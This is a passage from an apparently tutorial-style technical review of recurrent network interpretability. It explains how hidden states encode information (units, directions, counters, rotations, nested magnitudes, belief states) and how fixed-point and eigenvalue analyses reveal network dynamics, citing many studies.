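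Changing the coordinates of a network's hidden state, and adjusting the rest of the network to match, produces a new network that gives the same output for every input. Each unit in the new network can be a mixture of all the old ones. A unit that tracked quotations in the old network may therefore have no counterpart in the new one, so a claim about one unit describes the choice of coordinates rather than the computation.

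With tanh, this freedom nearly disappears. The network applies tanh to each unit separately, so mixing the units before tanh gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. The matrix R can only reorder units or flip their signs. The gates of an LSTM also multiply the cell state entry by entry, which Radford and colleagues suggest may encourage networks to represent a concept in a single unit. They offer this only as a possible explanation for the sentiment unit.

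Even when units are natural objects, a concept does not have to occupy one. Suppose q records whether the text is inside a quotation, p records whether the subject is plural, and two units hold

h₁ = q + p and h₂ = q − p

Both units respond to both facts, although two units are enough to represent them separately. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the features' directions overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that units can also be polysemantic when the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units, as in this example. Someone who coloured a novel by the value of h₁ might call h₁ a quotation unit if all the passages they looked at had singular subjects.

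Searching through many units makes such mistakes more likely. If an unrelated unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to match a concept in a small sample of text, a search through 4,096 units will find about four false matches on average. Chance could explain a match that someone saw on one page of coloured text, but not a unit that classifies 92% of a large set of new reviews correctly. Lakretz and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by comparing some of their ablations with 1,000 random ones of the same size.

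After these studies, much of interpretability research moved from single units to directions in the state and to learned components, such as those found by sparse autoencoders. Recent work on transformers has partly returned to single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. They found that the model's computation can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with the components of a sparse autoencoder, and they used the neurons to trace how a model produces its behaviour.

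*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that setting the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer to zero sharply reduced a language model's internal score for an emotion, and that increasing the number to 128 had little further effect. The researchers measured that score along directions in the residual stream, so the emotion itself was still a combination of many coordinates. A transformer recalculates these neurons' values for each token, so these results don't show whether a recurrent unit keeps one meaning as the network repeatedly updates its state.

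## How can a hidden state hold information that no single unit shows?

In the earlier example of two polysemantic units, h₁ = q + p and h₂ = q − p, q records whether the text is inside a quotation and p records whether the subject is plural. Neither unit reliably shows q on its own, but half their sum is exactly q, so the state holds this information. A code like this, which uses combinations of units, sizes or angles, is a numerical representation. Recurrent networks learn several kinds, and a tool that reads one kind can miss another completely.

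### Directions and linear probes

The recipe "half of h₁ plus half of h₂" defines a direction in the state space, and the state's position along that direction gives q. In a trained network nobody knows the recipe in advance, so researchers fit one, called a linear probe. They freeze the network, run labelled text through it and save the hidden states. They then search for the weights w and offset b that bring

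w · h + b

as close as possible to the labels, where w · h means multiplying each unit by its weight and adding up the results. Finally, they score the probe on states they did not use for fitting. Without this last step the score would mean little, because a probe with 512 weights can usually fit 500 examples perfectly even if the labels are random.

Superposition gives a hidden state many more usable directions than units, provided that only a few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear probe must be able to read each one. It also distinguishes storing features by adding up directions from making them readable by a linear probe, because a network may do the first without the second.

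The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions, and its strong version holds that they represent all concepts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists evidence for linear codes, such as probes that recover the board state from a transformer trained on Othello moves. It also lists counterexamples to the strong version, including a recurrent network that stores items by magnitude.

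### Counters

Some recurrent networks count by adding 1 to a unit or subtracting 1 from it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, worked out which designs can do this. An LSTM updates each entry of its cell state by

c(t+1) = forget gate · c(t) + input gate · candidate

If an LSTM's forget and input gates are both 1 and the candidate is +1 or −1, the cell-state entry goes up or down by one. A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1 because it is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, and a plain tanh network has the same limit. Both can count in small steps within that range, but a GRU would have to hold its gates at precise intermediate values, whereas an LSTM only needs gates that are fully open or fully closed. A plain ReLU network can count by using one unit for steps up and another for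 steps down, then comparing them.

Weiss and colleagues call the LSTM's counting unbounded, which is an idealisation. Korsky and Berwick (2019) prove in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* that ReLU networks with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states. An LSTM's count is also limited, because in the common 32-bit number format, repeatedly adding 1 stops increasing the total at about 16.8 million. Most sequences are far shorter than that.

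To see whether training finds this solution, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, but the GRU accepted strings with one b too many once n passed 38. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. Plots of the LSTM's cell state showed units that clearly served as counters, while the GRU had none.

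The LSTM's counter eventually failed because its gates were not quite fully open. Suppose each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts only 0.98. After 100 a's and 100 b's, the counter stands at 1 instead of 0, and one more b takes it to 0.02. The network would then accept a string with 100 a's and 101 b's. The trained LSTM made this kind of mistake on longer strings.

A single unit can act as a counter with a meaning we can name, such as "a's so far minus b's so far", although the information lies in the size of its value. Researchers have also extracted short programs from some networks whose states hold whole numbers.

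### Angles

Two units can also work like the hour hand of a clock. Let (h₁, h₂) be a point on a circle, starting at (1, 0), and let each input x rotate it by an angle θ = 30° × x:

h₁(t+1) = cos θ · h₁(t) − sin θ · h₂(t)

h₂(t+1) = sin θ · h₁(t) + cos θ · h₂(t)

The inputs 9 and 5 rotate the point by 270° and then 150°. The total of 420° is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock, so the network has added 9 and 5 modulo 12. The state is now (0.5, 0.87). The two units together give the hour, but neither does alone, because h₁ is also 0.5 at 10 o'clock and h₂ is also 0.87 at 4 o'clock.

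Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that networks built from such rotations can do any finite calculation of this type where the order of the inputs doesn't matter. These networks cannot follow a shell game, because swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. To track parity, a network only needs to rotate its state by a half turn at each 1, or multiply a single unit by −1. A network that multiplies each unit only by positive numbers cannot reverse a sign, so Ebrahimi and Memisevic place Mamba among the designs that cannot track parity.

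Ebrahimi and Memisevic designed these rotations into their networks. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that an ordinary network can learn them. The network had 256 tanh units, and it read two numbers and had to give their sum modulo 113. After training on 30% of the possible pairs, it answered the rest correctly. Its states used six circles that turned at different speeds. For numbers a and b, the final state contained

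cos(2πk(a + b)/113) and sin(2πk(a + b)/113)

for k = 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54, each spread across many units.

Removing any one circle from the output layer left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three reduced it to 87.3%, removing four to 28.3%, and removing all six to chance. Combining circles probably helps because the 113 answers are only about 3° apart on one circle, and neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another.

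Feed-forward networks learn much the same method. In the network that *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes, each neuron responds to a single frequency and has its own starting angle, so a person can describe each neuron separately. Rangamani's task involved adding only two numbers, so it doesn't test whether a learned angle stays accurate over a long sequence. The 432-parameter network from *AlgZoo* also uses a rotating phase.

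### Magnitudes

The digits 3, 1 and 4 fit into one unit as 0.314:

0.314 = 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.001

The digits 3, 1 and 4 can be stored in order as the single number 0.314, where each digit's scale marks its position. Multiplying by 10 gives 3.14, whose whole part is the first digit. Subtracting 3 leaves 0.14, and repeating these steps gives the other digits. Adding (5 − 1) × 0.01 changes the second digit from 1 to 5, giving 0.354. A linear probe cannot read the second digit, because that digit runs from 0 to 9 ten times as the stored number rises from 0 to 1, and no straight line fits this pattern.

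*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) found a similar code in small GRUs. The networks read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat them in order. During the repetition, each network received its previous output as its next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all solved the task, the smallest with 95% accuracy.

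The researchers first looked for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. They took the final states from two sequences, copied one state's values along the directions for chosen positions into the other, and checked whether the network then produced the correct mixture of the two sequences. This failed on smaller networks, so they tried directions for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which also failed on the smallest networks.

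They then looked at the gates. In a network with 1,024 units, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, so different units stored different tokens. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, so the network wrote each token at a smaller scale than the one before. This suggested a state of the form

h = s(1) E(first token) + s(2) E(second token) + s(3) E(third token) + …

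where E gives each token a fixed direction and the scale s shrinks from one position to the next. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

To test this, they learned values for E and s while keeping the GRU frozen. They then replaced the token at position j by adding s(j) · (E(new token) − E(old token)) to the state, the same edit that turns 0.314 into 0.354. The table gives the accuracy of the three kinds of edit.

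| Units in the GRU | Directions for single tokens | Directions for pairs | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With 64 units, accuracy fell from 87% to 21% when the researchers stopped the edit from learning how the scale shrinks.

Linear methods missed this code because a token has the same direction at every position, so any one direction mixes information from all positions. A linear probe recovered about 1% of sequences from the 64-unit networks. A small feed-forward network trained to read the whole sequence at once recovered only 4%, even though it could learn nonlinear functions. A probe that repeatedly identified the token with the largest magnitude and subtracted it from the state recovered 97%. The original GRU reads its memory similarly.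 The token with the largest magnitude determines the output, and when that output comes back as the next input, the network can remove it from the state.

Linear methods can work on small states, so size alone does not explain why they failed. When the researchers trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as input, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences. Without that feedback, the networks could not peel off the layers, and they learned a linear code instead.

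The magnitude edit also worked on the largest networks, even though they had separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate gates that close one after another. A successful edit is therefore evidence that a network uses a particular code, but it doesn't rule out a different one. Onion codes suit only tasks that use the items in order or in reverse, and nobody has shown them in large language models. Transformers may use magnitude differently. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that direction mainly controls where attention goes and magnitude affects how strongly later layers process a token.

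### Probabilities of hidden causes

A hidden state can also hold a probability distribution. For example, a source might repeat a three-step cycle, producing a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. An observer sees the digits but not the step. Before any digit arrives, each step is equally likely to come next. If the first digit is 1, it is twice as likely to have come from the "1" step as from the random step. The next step is therefore the random step with probability 2/3 and the "0" step with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the next step is equally likely to be "0" or "1".

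This distribution is called a belief state. The general rule for updating it is

new belief = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

where η is the list of current probabilities and T(x) is a matrix with the probabilities of producing the digit x and moving from one step to another. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was before any digit arrived. But the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for later digits.

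*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks trained only to predict the next token represent beliefs, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of the source producing the tokens. One source had three hidden states and infinitely many possible beliefs, which form a fractal when drawn as points in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from a transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the three probabilities, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

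Another source produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. For this source, many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The representation was spread over several layers, and the final layer alone did not contain it. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that training on the next token does not guarantee a belief state at the network's output layer.

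If two histories lead a purely recurrent network to the same full state, all its later predictions will be the same for both. A network that predicts perfectly must therefore have different states for any two histories with different futures. In practice, a linear map can often read the belief from the state, though this argument doesn't require it. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs as in transformers. For LSTMs and transformers, the angles between mapped states matched the angles between the true beliefs with R² of 0.99 or higher. The match was poor for untrained networks.

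*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes this geometry as universal in various deep networks, including RNNs and transformers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, report a case where an LSTM failed to learn the right predictions. Each sequence came from a new source with five hidden states and began with a description of that source. The average gap between the uncertainty of a network's predictions and the correct uncertainty was 0.024 bits for Mamba, 0.049 for a transformer and 0.411 for the LSTM, which was no better than a plain feed-forward network at 0.40. Mamba's final-layer states formed five clusters, one for each hidden state of the source. Riechers and colleagues used the same source throughout training, so a network could build the update rule into its weights. With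 a new source each time, the LSTM also had to store the rule in its state, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Number patterns in language models

Different kinds of language model also encode numbers in a similar way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in transformers, Mamba and LSTMs. In all three, the vectors contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. This looks like evidence that all the models represent the last digit.

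The researchers trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and fitted linear probes to read a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, scored 78. The LSTM scored at chance, although its pattern with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text has the same periods, so the pattern alone does not show that a model has learned anything about digits.

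Fu and colleagues prove that a repeating pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed. A one-dimensional example shows why it is not sufficient. Each number below 100 can be written as n = 10m + r, where r is the last digit, and represented by r + Bm. If B = 0.01, numbers ending in 3 lie between 3.00 and 3.09, and numbers ending in 4 lie between 4.00 and 4.09, so they are easy to separate. If B = 1, the first group runs from 3 to 12 and the second from 4 to 13, so they overlap almost completely. In both cases the averages of the two groups differ by exactly 1, which produces the same repeating pattern.

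The LSTM learned readable digits once it had layer-skipping connections, so recurrence itself was not the obstacle. But this result comes from input vectors, which are the same each time a given number appears, so it doesn't show what the LSTM's hidden state holds after reading a number in context.

### What a successful probe shows

If a probe does well on new examples, the state contains information about the label in a form that a simple model can extract. But training didn't necessarily put the information there. Ebrahimi and Memisevic got perfect accuracy on parity from a linear recurrent network with random, untrained weights by fitting only a linear output layer to two examples. Researchers therefore also run probes on untrained networks, as Riechers and colleagues did.

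A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared how clearly the layers of language models represent magnitudes with the effect of changing those representations. Changing them had about four times as much effect as a control in the early layers, where the representations were weakest, but barely more effect than the control in later layers, where they were strongest.

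A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing. The 64-unit GRUs stored whole sequences that a linear probe almost never recovered. A probe fitted at one time step may also fail at the next if the network moves information between units.

### Two descriptions of one state

A numerical description of a recurrent network always exists, since the weights and the update rule give every later state exactly. A semantic description needs a way to read a nameable variable from the state, which we can write as q = g(h), and a rule for how that variable changes. The two describe one mechanism if

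g(F(h, x)) = G(g(h), x)

where F updates the state and G updates the variable, and if the output depends on the state only through that variable. In the clock, F rotates the point by 150° and G adds five hours. It makes no difference whether we rotate the point and then read the hour, or read the hour and then add five.

A state can meet this condition without a meaningful unit, or even a meaningful direction. The GRU with nested magnitudes has neither, but "the second token is now c" still describes its state and predicts its output. The clock works as well with its zero at the top. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

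When the next state or output depends on details that g ignores, only the numerical description still predicts what the network does. This happens to the LSTM's counter as it drifts. For short strings, the number of a's minus the number of b's predicts the same answers as the cell's value. After a few hundred letters, that difference may be 0 while the cell holds 3, and only the cell's value predicts that the network will reject a correct string. An untrained random network may have no useful semantic description.

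Showing that no semantic description exists is much harder than finding one. If Csordás and colleagues had stopped after their first two hypotheses, the smallest GRUs would have appeared to have only a numerical description.

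## How are fixed points found, and what do they show?

Probes and edits show what a hidden state contains at one moment. To find out where the state will go next, researchers usually start with the network's fixed points. The one-unit network with a feedback weight of 2 has three, at −0.96, 0 and +0.96, which can be found with a simple graph. For networks with hundreds of units, the usual search method is the one Sussillo and Barak described in *Opening the Black Box* (2013).

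### Searching for states that stay put

Attractors are easy to find, because the state of a running network moves to them by itself. Unstable fixed points are harder, because the state moves away. Sussillo and Barak's search finds both by measuring how far the state would move in one step:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

Here F is the update rule, x is the constant input, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. The value of q is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. The procedure has five steps.

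1. Choose a constant input, often zero.
2. Run the network on its task and save some of the hidden states it passes through.
3. Starting from each saved state, adjust h little by little to make q smaller, without changing the network's weights.
4. Where q ends up at practically zero, record a fixed point. Where it is small but not zero, record a slow point.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each recorded point, and then the Jacobian's eigenvalues.

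In the one-unit network, q(h) = ½ (tanh(2h) − h)². If we start at h = 0.1 and run the network, the state goes to 0.20 and eventually to 0.96. If we instead adjust h to lower q, it goes back to 0. Every start between −0.44 and 0.44 leads the search to 0, and starts further out lead to −0.96 or +0.96, so a handful of starts finds all three. (Sussillo and Barak wrote q for networks that change continuously in time. The version for networks that move in steps appears in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), among other places.)

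A slow point can matter as much as a fixed point. Suppose the one-unit network is at +0.96 and we hold its input at −0.54, slightly beyond the value of about −0.53 needed to switch it. The positive attractor no longer exists, but the state still takes 42 steps to turn negative, and it spends about 30 of them between 0.8 and 0.6. At h = 0.71 it moves by only 0.0036 per step. The search finds a minimum of q there, which Sussillo and Barak call a ghost, because a slightly weaker input would produce a real fixed point nearby.

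### What the eigenvalues mean

Near a fixed point h*, we can write the state as h* + δ, where δ is a small displacement. One step of the network then gives

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

where J is the Jacobian at h*. Replacing the full update rule with this matrix is known as linearisation. An eigenvector of J is a direction in which the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips a displacement, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. After t steps, a displacement in that direction is λᵗ times its original size. It halves in ln 0.5 / ln |λ| steps if |λ| is below 1.

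| Size of the eigenvalue | Effect on a small disturbance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves in 1 step |
| 0.9 | halves in about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | halves in about 69 steps |
| 1 | neither grows nor shrinks |
| 1.1 | doubles in about 7 steps |

Directions with eigenvalues near 1 can therefore serve as memory. Over a 20-step task, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 82% of an input's effect, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.5 keeps about a millionth. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs and describe rotation in a plane, as in the two-unit clock from the previous section. The clock's eigenvalues have size 1, so the hand turns without changing length.

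In continuous time, a direction is stable if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative. In the tutorial *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, Pollock (2020) warns that this test and the discrete-time one hold only close to the fixed point. For example, linearising around the unstable point at 0 predicts that the one-unit state will keep doubling, but the actual state levels off.

A saddle is a fixed point with some eigenvalues larger than 1 in magnitude and others smaller. It works like a mountain pass, where a ball rolling down from either ridge reaches the pass and then continues into one of two valleys. In a network with 1,000 units, a saddle may attract the state in 999 directions and repel it in one, so states from a large region move towards it and then split between two attractors. Minimising q finds saddles, but running the network forwards or backwards does not.

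### A network that stores three bits

In Sussillo and Barak's best-known example, a recurrent network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally sends a short pulse of +1 or −1. Each output has to give the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, so the network has to remember one of eight combinations of signs.

We could build such a network from three separate latching units. Each has three fixed points, so together they have 27. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of bit values, and we can picture them as the corners of a cube. Twelve are saddles with one unstable direction. They lie at the midpoints of the cube's edges, where one bit is between its two values. Six have two unstable directions, and one has three.

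Sussillo and Barak instead trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units, without specifying that it should use attractors. They collected 600 states from runs that covered every change of memory, started a search from each with the input at zero, and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction. That is more than the 12 edges of a cube, because some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

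To test whether the network uses the saddles, the researchers varied the size of the pulse that causes one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (+1, −1, −1). As the pulse grew from zero, the state passed closer to the saddle, and then the network switched to the new memory. This is better evidence than the map of fixed points alone because it comes from the running network, but it covers only one of the 24 transitions that change a single bit.

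This explanation does not need to identify most of the network's 1,000 units. When no pulse is arriving, knowing which basin contains the state is enough to predict all three outputs.

### Oscillations and slow surfaces

Another of their networks, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. The researchers kept this input on while searching for fixed points, because the ones they found don't exist without it. Each frequency had a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the network's state traces. Its two unstable directions formed a complex pair, so a small displacement would spiral outwards. The speed of that rotation closely matched the required frequency for all 51 inputs, even though the network's states circle a long way from the fixed point. Linearisation cannot explain the height of the wave, however, because a linear spiral would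 grow forever.

In a third task, a network with 100 units received pulses between −1 and 1 and had to output the average of the latest two. It therefore had to store two continuous quantities. The search found a curved sheet of slow points, with two directions along the sheet in which disturbances hardly faded. The sheet contained two fixed points, and the state drifted visibly over 1,000 seconds of simulated time. But a trial lasted only about 30 seconds, and in that time a state anywhere on the sheet barely moved.

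Sussillo and Barak also replaced this network with linear approximations, always using the one around the slow point nearest to the current state. After a new pulse, the linear version stored the pulse's value with a typical error of about 0.08. It was less accurate at shifting the previous pulse's value into the place for the older one. The typical error there was about 0.27, which is large for pulses that range only from −1 to 1.

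### Choices that affect what the search finds

A search needs a cutoff for how small q must be. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts fixed points when the squared movement is below 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues object in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) that such cutoffs are subjective. But Sussillo and Barak argue that few real tasks need a perfect memory, so a state that barely moves can serve as a fixed point. That suggests setting the cutoff by the length of the task. At q = 10⁻¹⁰ the state would need about 70,000 steps to move a distance of 1, but at q = 10⁻⁴ it would need only about 70.

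The starting states matter too. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) reports searches from 10,000 states that the networks visited while classifying reviews. The study of rhythm switching used six starting states per rhythm: the average state and five slightly altered copies. Searches from states so close together can find a fixed point near the average state, but they can't show that it's the only one.

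Researchers also choose which of the points they find to analyse. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) searched from 1,000 states in each memory period, found about 1,000 slow points, and used only the slowest 100 in its eigenvalue analysis. Its average eigenvalues therefore describe the parts of the state space best suited to memory, which may not be typical.

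Minimising q is not guaranteed to find every fixed point, however many starting points a researcher uses. In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) instead try to solve the fixed-point equations over the whole state space by following special curves through it.

Noise can shift fixed points, so *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) searches for them once accounting for noise and once ignoring it.

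### When the input keeps changing

Each fixed point belongs to one constant input, so the fixed points found with zero input may not describe how a network behaves on real inputs. Studies of sentiment classifiers, such as *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), search with zero input, although a real review supplies a word at every step. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), which studies recurrent networks that train other networks, starts with zero input and then examines how the behaviour changes with other inputs.

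*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) applied the method to a network whose fixed point moves at every step. The network, the Continuous Thought Machine, is a recurrent image classifier with 4,096 units. It takes 50 steps per image, drawing on different parts of the image at different steps, and keeps a running record of which units are active together. At each step, Hannagan froze this record, the image features and the units' recent history, then applied the update repeatedly to see where the state would settle. It settled in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. The network's actual state was an average distance of 41.4 from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous step's, which shows that the state followed the moving fixed point one step behind.

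The largest eigenvalue at these fixed points was typically 0.15, so a disturbance to the state alone disappears within a few steps. Information that lasts longer must therefore be stored mainly in the record and the recent history, which the analysis held constant. Hannagan also found attracting fixed points in a network whose recurrent part had not been trained, so their existence is little evidence of what a network has learned.

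Training did make one property much stronger. Although every eigenvalue was well below 1, a single step could stretch some disturbances to about three times their size. This is possible when the eigenvectors are not at right angles, as in

a(t+1) = 0.5 a(t) + 4 b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5 b(t)

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but if we start with a = 0 and b = 1, a goes to 4, 4, 3 and 2 before it fades. A researcher who reads only the eigenvalues would miss this growth. The halving times in the table above apply along single eigenvectors, and a mixture of them can grow before it shrinks.

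### Chaotic networks

Some networks have too many fixed points to list. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022) studied random, untrained tanh networks with connections strong enough to make them chaotic. They showed that the number of fixed points grows exponentially with the number of units. A single network with 100 units had about 40,000. In large networks, all the fixed points are unstable. They lie on a thin shell inside the shell where the network's state moves, so the state never reaches them.

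The fixed points still give a rough description of where a chaotic network goes, though far less than the complete map they gave for the three-bit memory. Stubenrauch and colleagues predicted the network's motion by linearising around the nearest fixed point, and the prediction had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real motion. The later version of this work, *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (2025), adds that each fixed point repels the state in relatively few directions, so the state is drawn towards one fixed point after another as it passes them.

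### Linear approximations that switch

The standard method finds a set of fixed points but provides no rule for choosing which one to use for a given state. If we pick the nearest and run the linear approximation from there, small errors build up until its path diverges from the network's. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) therefore had to restart the standard approximation from the network's true state at every step.

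One alternative to the standard method trains three things together: the recurrent network, a small feed-forward network that takes any state and returns a fixed point or slow point to linearise around, and the resulting linear approximation. The approximation has to solve the task by itself and stay close to the recurrent network. On a three-bit memory task with 100-unit GRUs, the approximation had much less error when run through whole sequences than the standard method had in single steps.

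Joint training is a good way to build a network that people can follow, but a poor way to explain an existing one, because it can change that network. On the three-bit task, the jointly trained GRUs had eight fixed points, arranged differently from those of an ordinary GRU. When Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU, joint training changed its fixed points too. They saw no dramatic change on two other problems. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task end up with the same overall arrangement of fixed points, even when their weights differ widely. The GRU results show that this may not hold if the training method changes.

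### Networks with a few collective variables

A low-rank network has a weight matrix that passes all recurrent influence through a few numbers. In the simplest case, rank one, each weight is a product of two numbers, W_ij = m_i n_j. The units then influence each other only through the single sum κ = n · h, and the update becomes

κ(t+1) = n · tanh(m κ(t) + U x(t))

For a constant input, this is one equation in one unknown, so we can plot it and see every fixed point. With 100 units, every m_i = 1, every n_i = 0.02 and no input, we get κ(t+1) = 2 tanh(κ(t)). κ/2 then follows the same rule as the one-unit latching network, so this network stores only one bit despite having 10,000 weights.

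Ordinary training doesn't produce such matrices, but *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) fits a low-rank network to the activity of an ordinary one. In the main example, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to judge, and must decide whether that signal is positive or negative on average. A rank-one network reproduced the activity accurately and did the task. Its weights also suggested that a different group of units handles each cue, and switching off the same units in the original network confirmed this.

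The number of variables depends on the task. For example, a network that had to report the signal from K steps earlier needed a higher rank as K grew. The fitted weights are also an unreliable guide to the original weights. In a test on a network whose true rank was one, the two sets of weights had a correlation of only 0.57, although the two networks behaved almost identically.

Deleting the smaller parts of a trained weight matrix works much less well. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, split the weights of 100-unit networks into components and kept only the largest. One network trained on a similar decision task needed 88 components to perform as before. Adding the 61st made it worse, because a small change early in the state's path led to the wrong final state. They then ranked components by how much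 removing each one changes the next step, measured at states the network visits. The top 15 in this ranking were enough. When they measured at random states instead, the same number of components performed much worse, so here too the result depends on which states the researcher samples.

### Networks whose fixed points can be calculated exactly

As long as the same units stay on, a ReLU network is exactly linear, because a ReLU changes only negative numbers. Finding a fixed point then only means solving linear equations. Consider a single unit with

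h(t+1) = 0.5 · max(0, h(t)) + 1

If h is positive, a fixed point must satisfy h = 0.5h + 1, which gives h = 2, consistent with the assumption. If h is negative, the equation is h = 1, which contradicts the assumption. The only fixed point is therefore 2, and finding it this way required no cutoff or starting state.

A network with N units has 2ᴺ patterns of on and off, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units, which is too many to check one by one. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) introduces SCYFI, an algorithm that locates fixed points and cycles exactly, often in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, though it can miss some. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* that a low-rank network can reach only a small share of the patterns. A rank-two network with 100 units can reach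 at most 5,051, so a computer can check them all. On a network with 17 fixed points, their method found every one, while SCYFI generally missed some for the same amount of computation. For higher ranks, checking every reachable pattern may again take too long.

Exact linearity also helps locate the borders between basins. A border consists of the states that flow into a saddle, called the saddle's stable manifold. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) start at the saddle, where the stable eigenvectors give the border's direction, and trace the border backwards from one linear region to the next. The border shows how far a disturbance can push the state before it ends up at another attractor, which a list of fixed points doesn't show. The method assumes that each state has only one predecessor, which is not true of every trained network.

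### Curved surfaces instead of straight lines

Besides criticising the subjective cutoffs, Marraffa and colleagues argue that linearisation is valid only around true fixed points, not slow points, and that no single linear approximation can contain two separate attractors or a stable cycle. Sussillo and Barak disagree about slow points, holding that linearisation is valid there if the leftover motion is small compared with the linear part. Sussillo and Barak's own sine-wave network illustrates the second limitation.

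The alternative uses spectral submanifolds, which are smooth surfaces that are tangent to the slowest directions at a fixed point. They curve to follow the network's motion far beyond the region where linearisation works. Nearby trajectories quickly converge to the surface, so the motion along it describes the network's behaviour after the first few moments. Marraffa and colleagues fit polynomials to both the surface and the motion on it.

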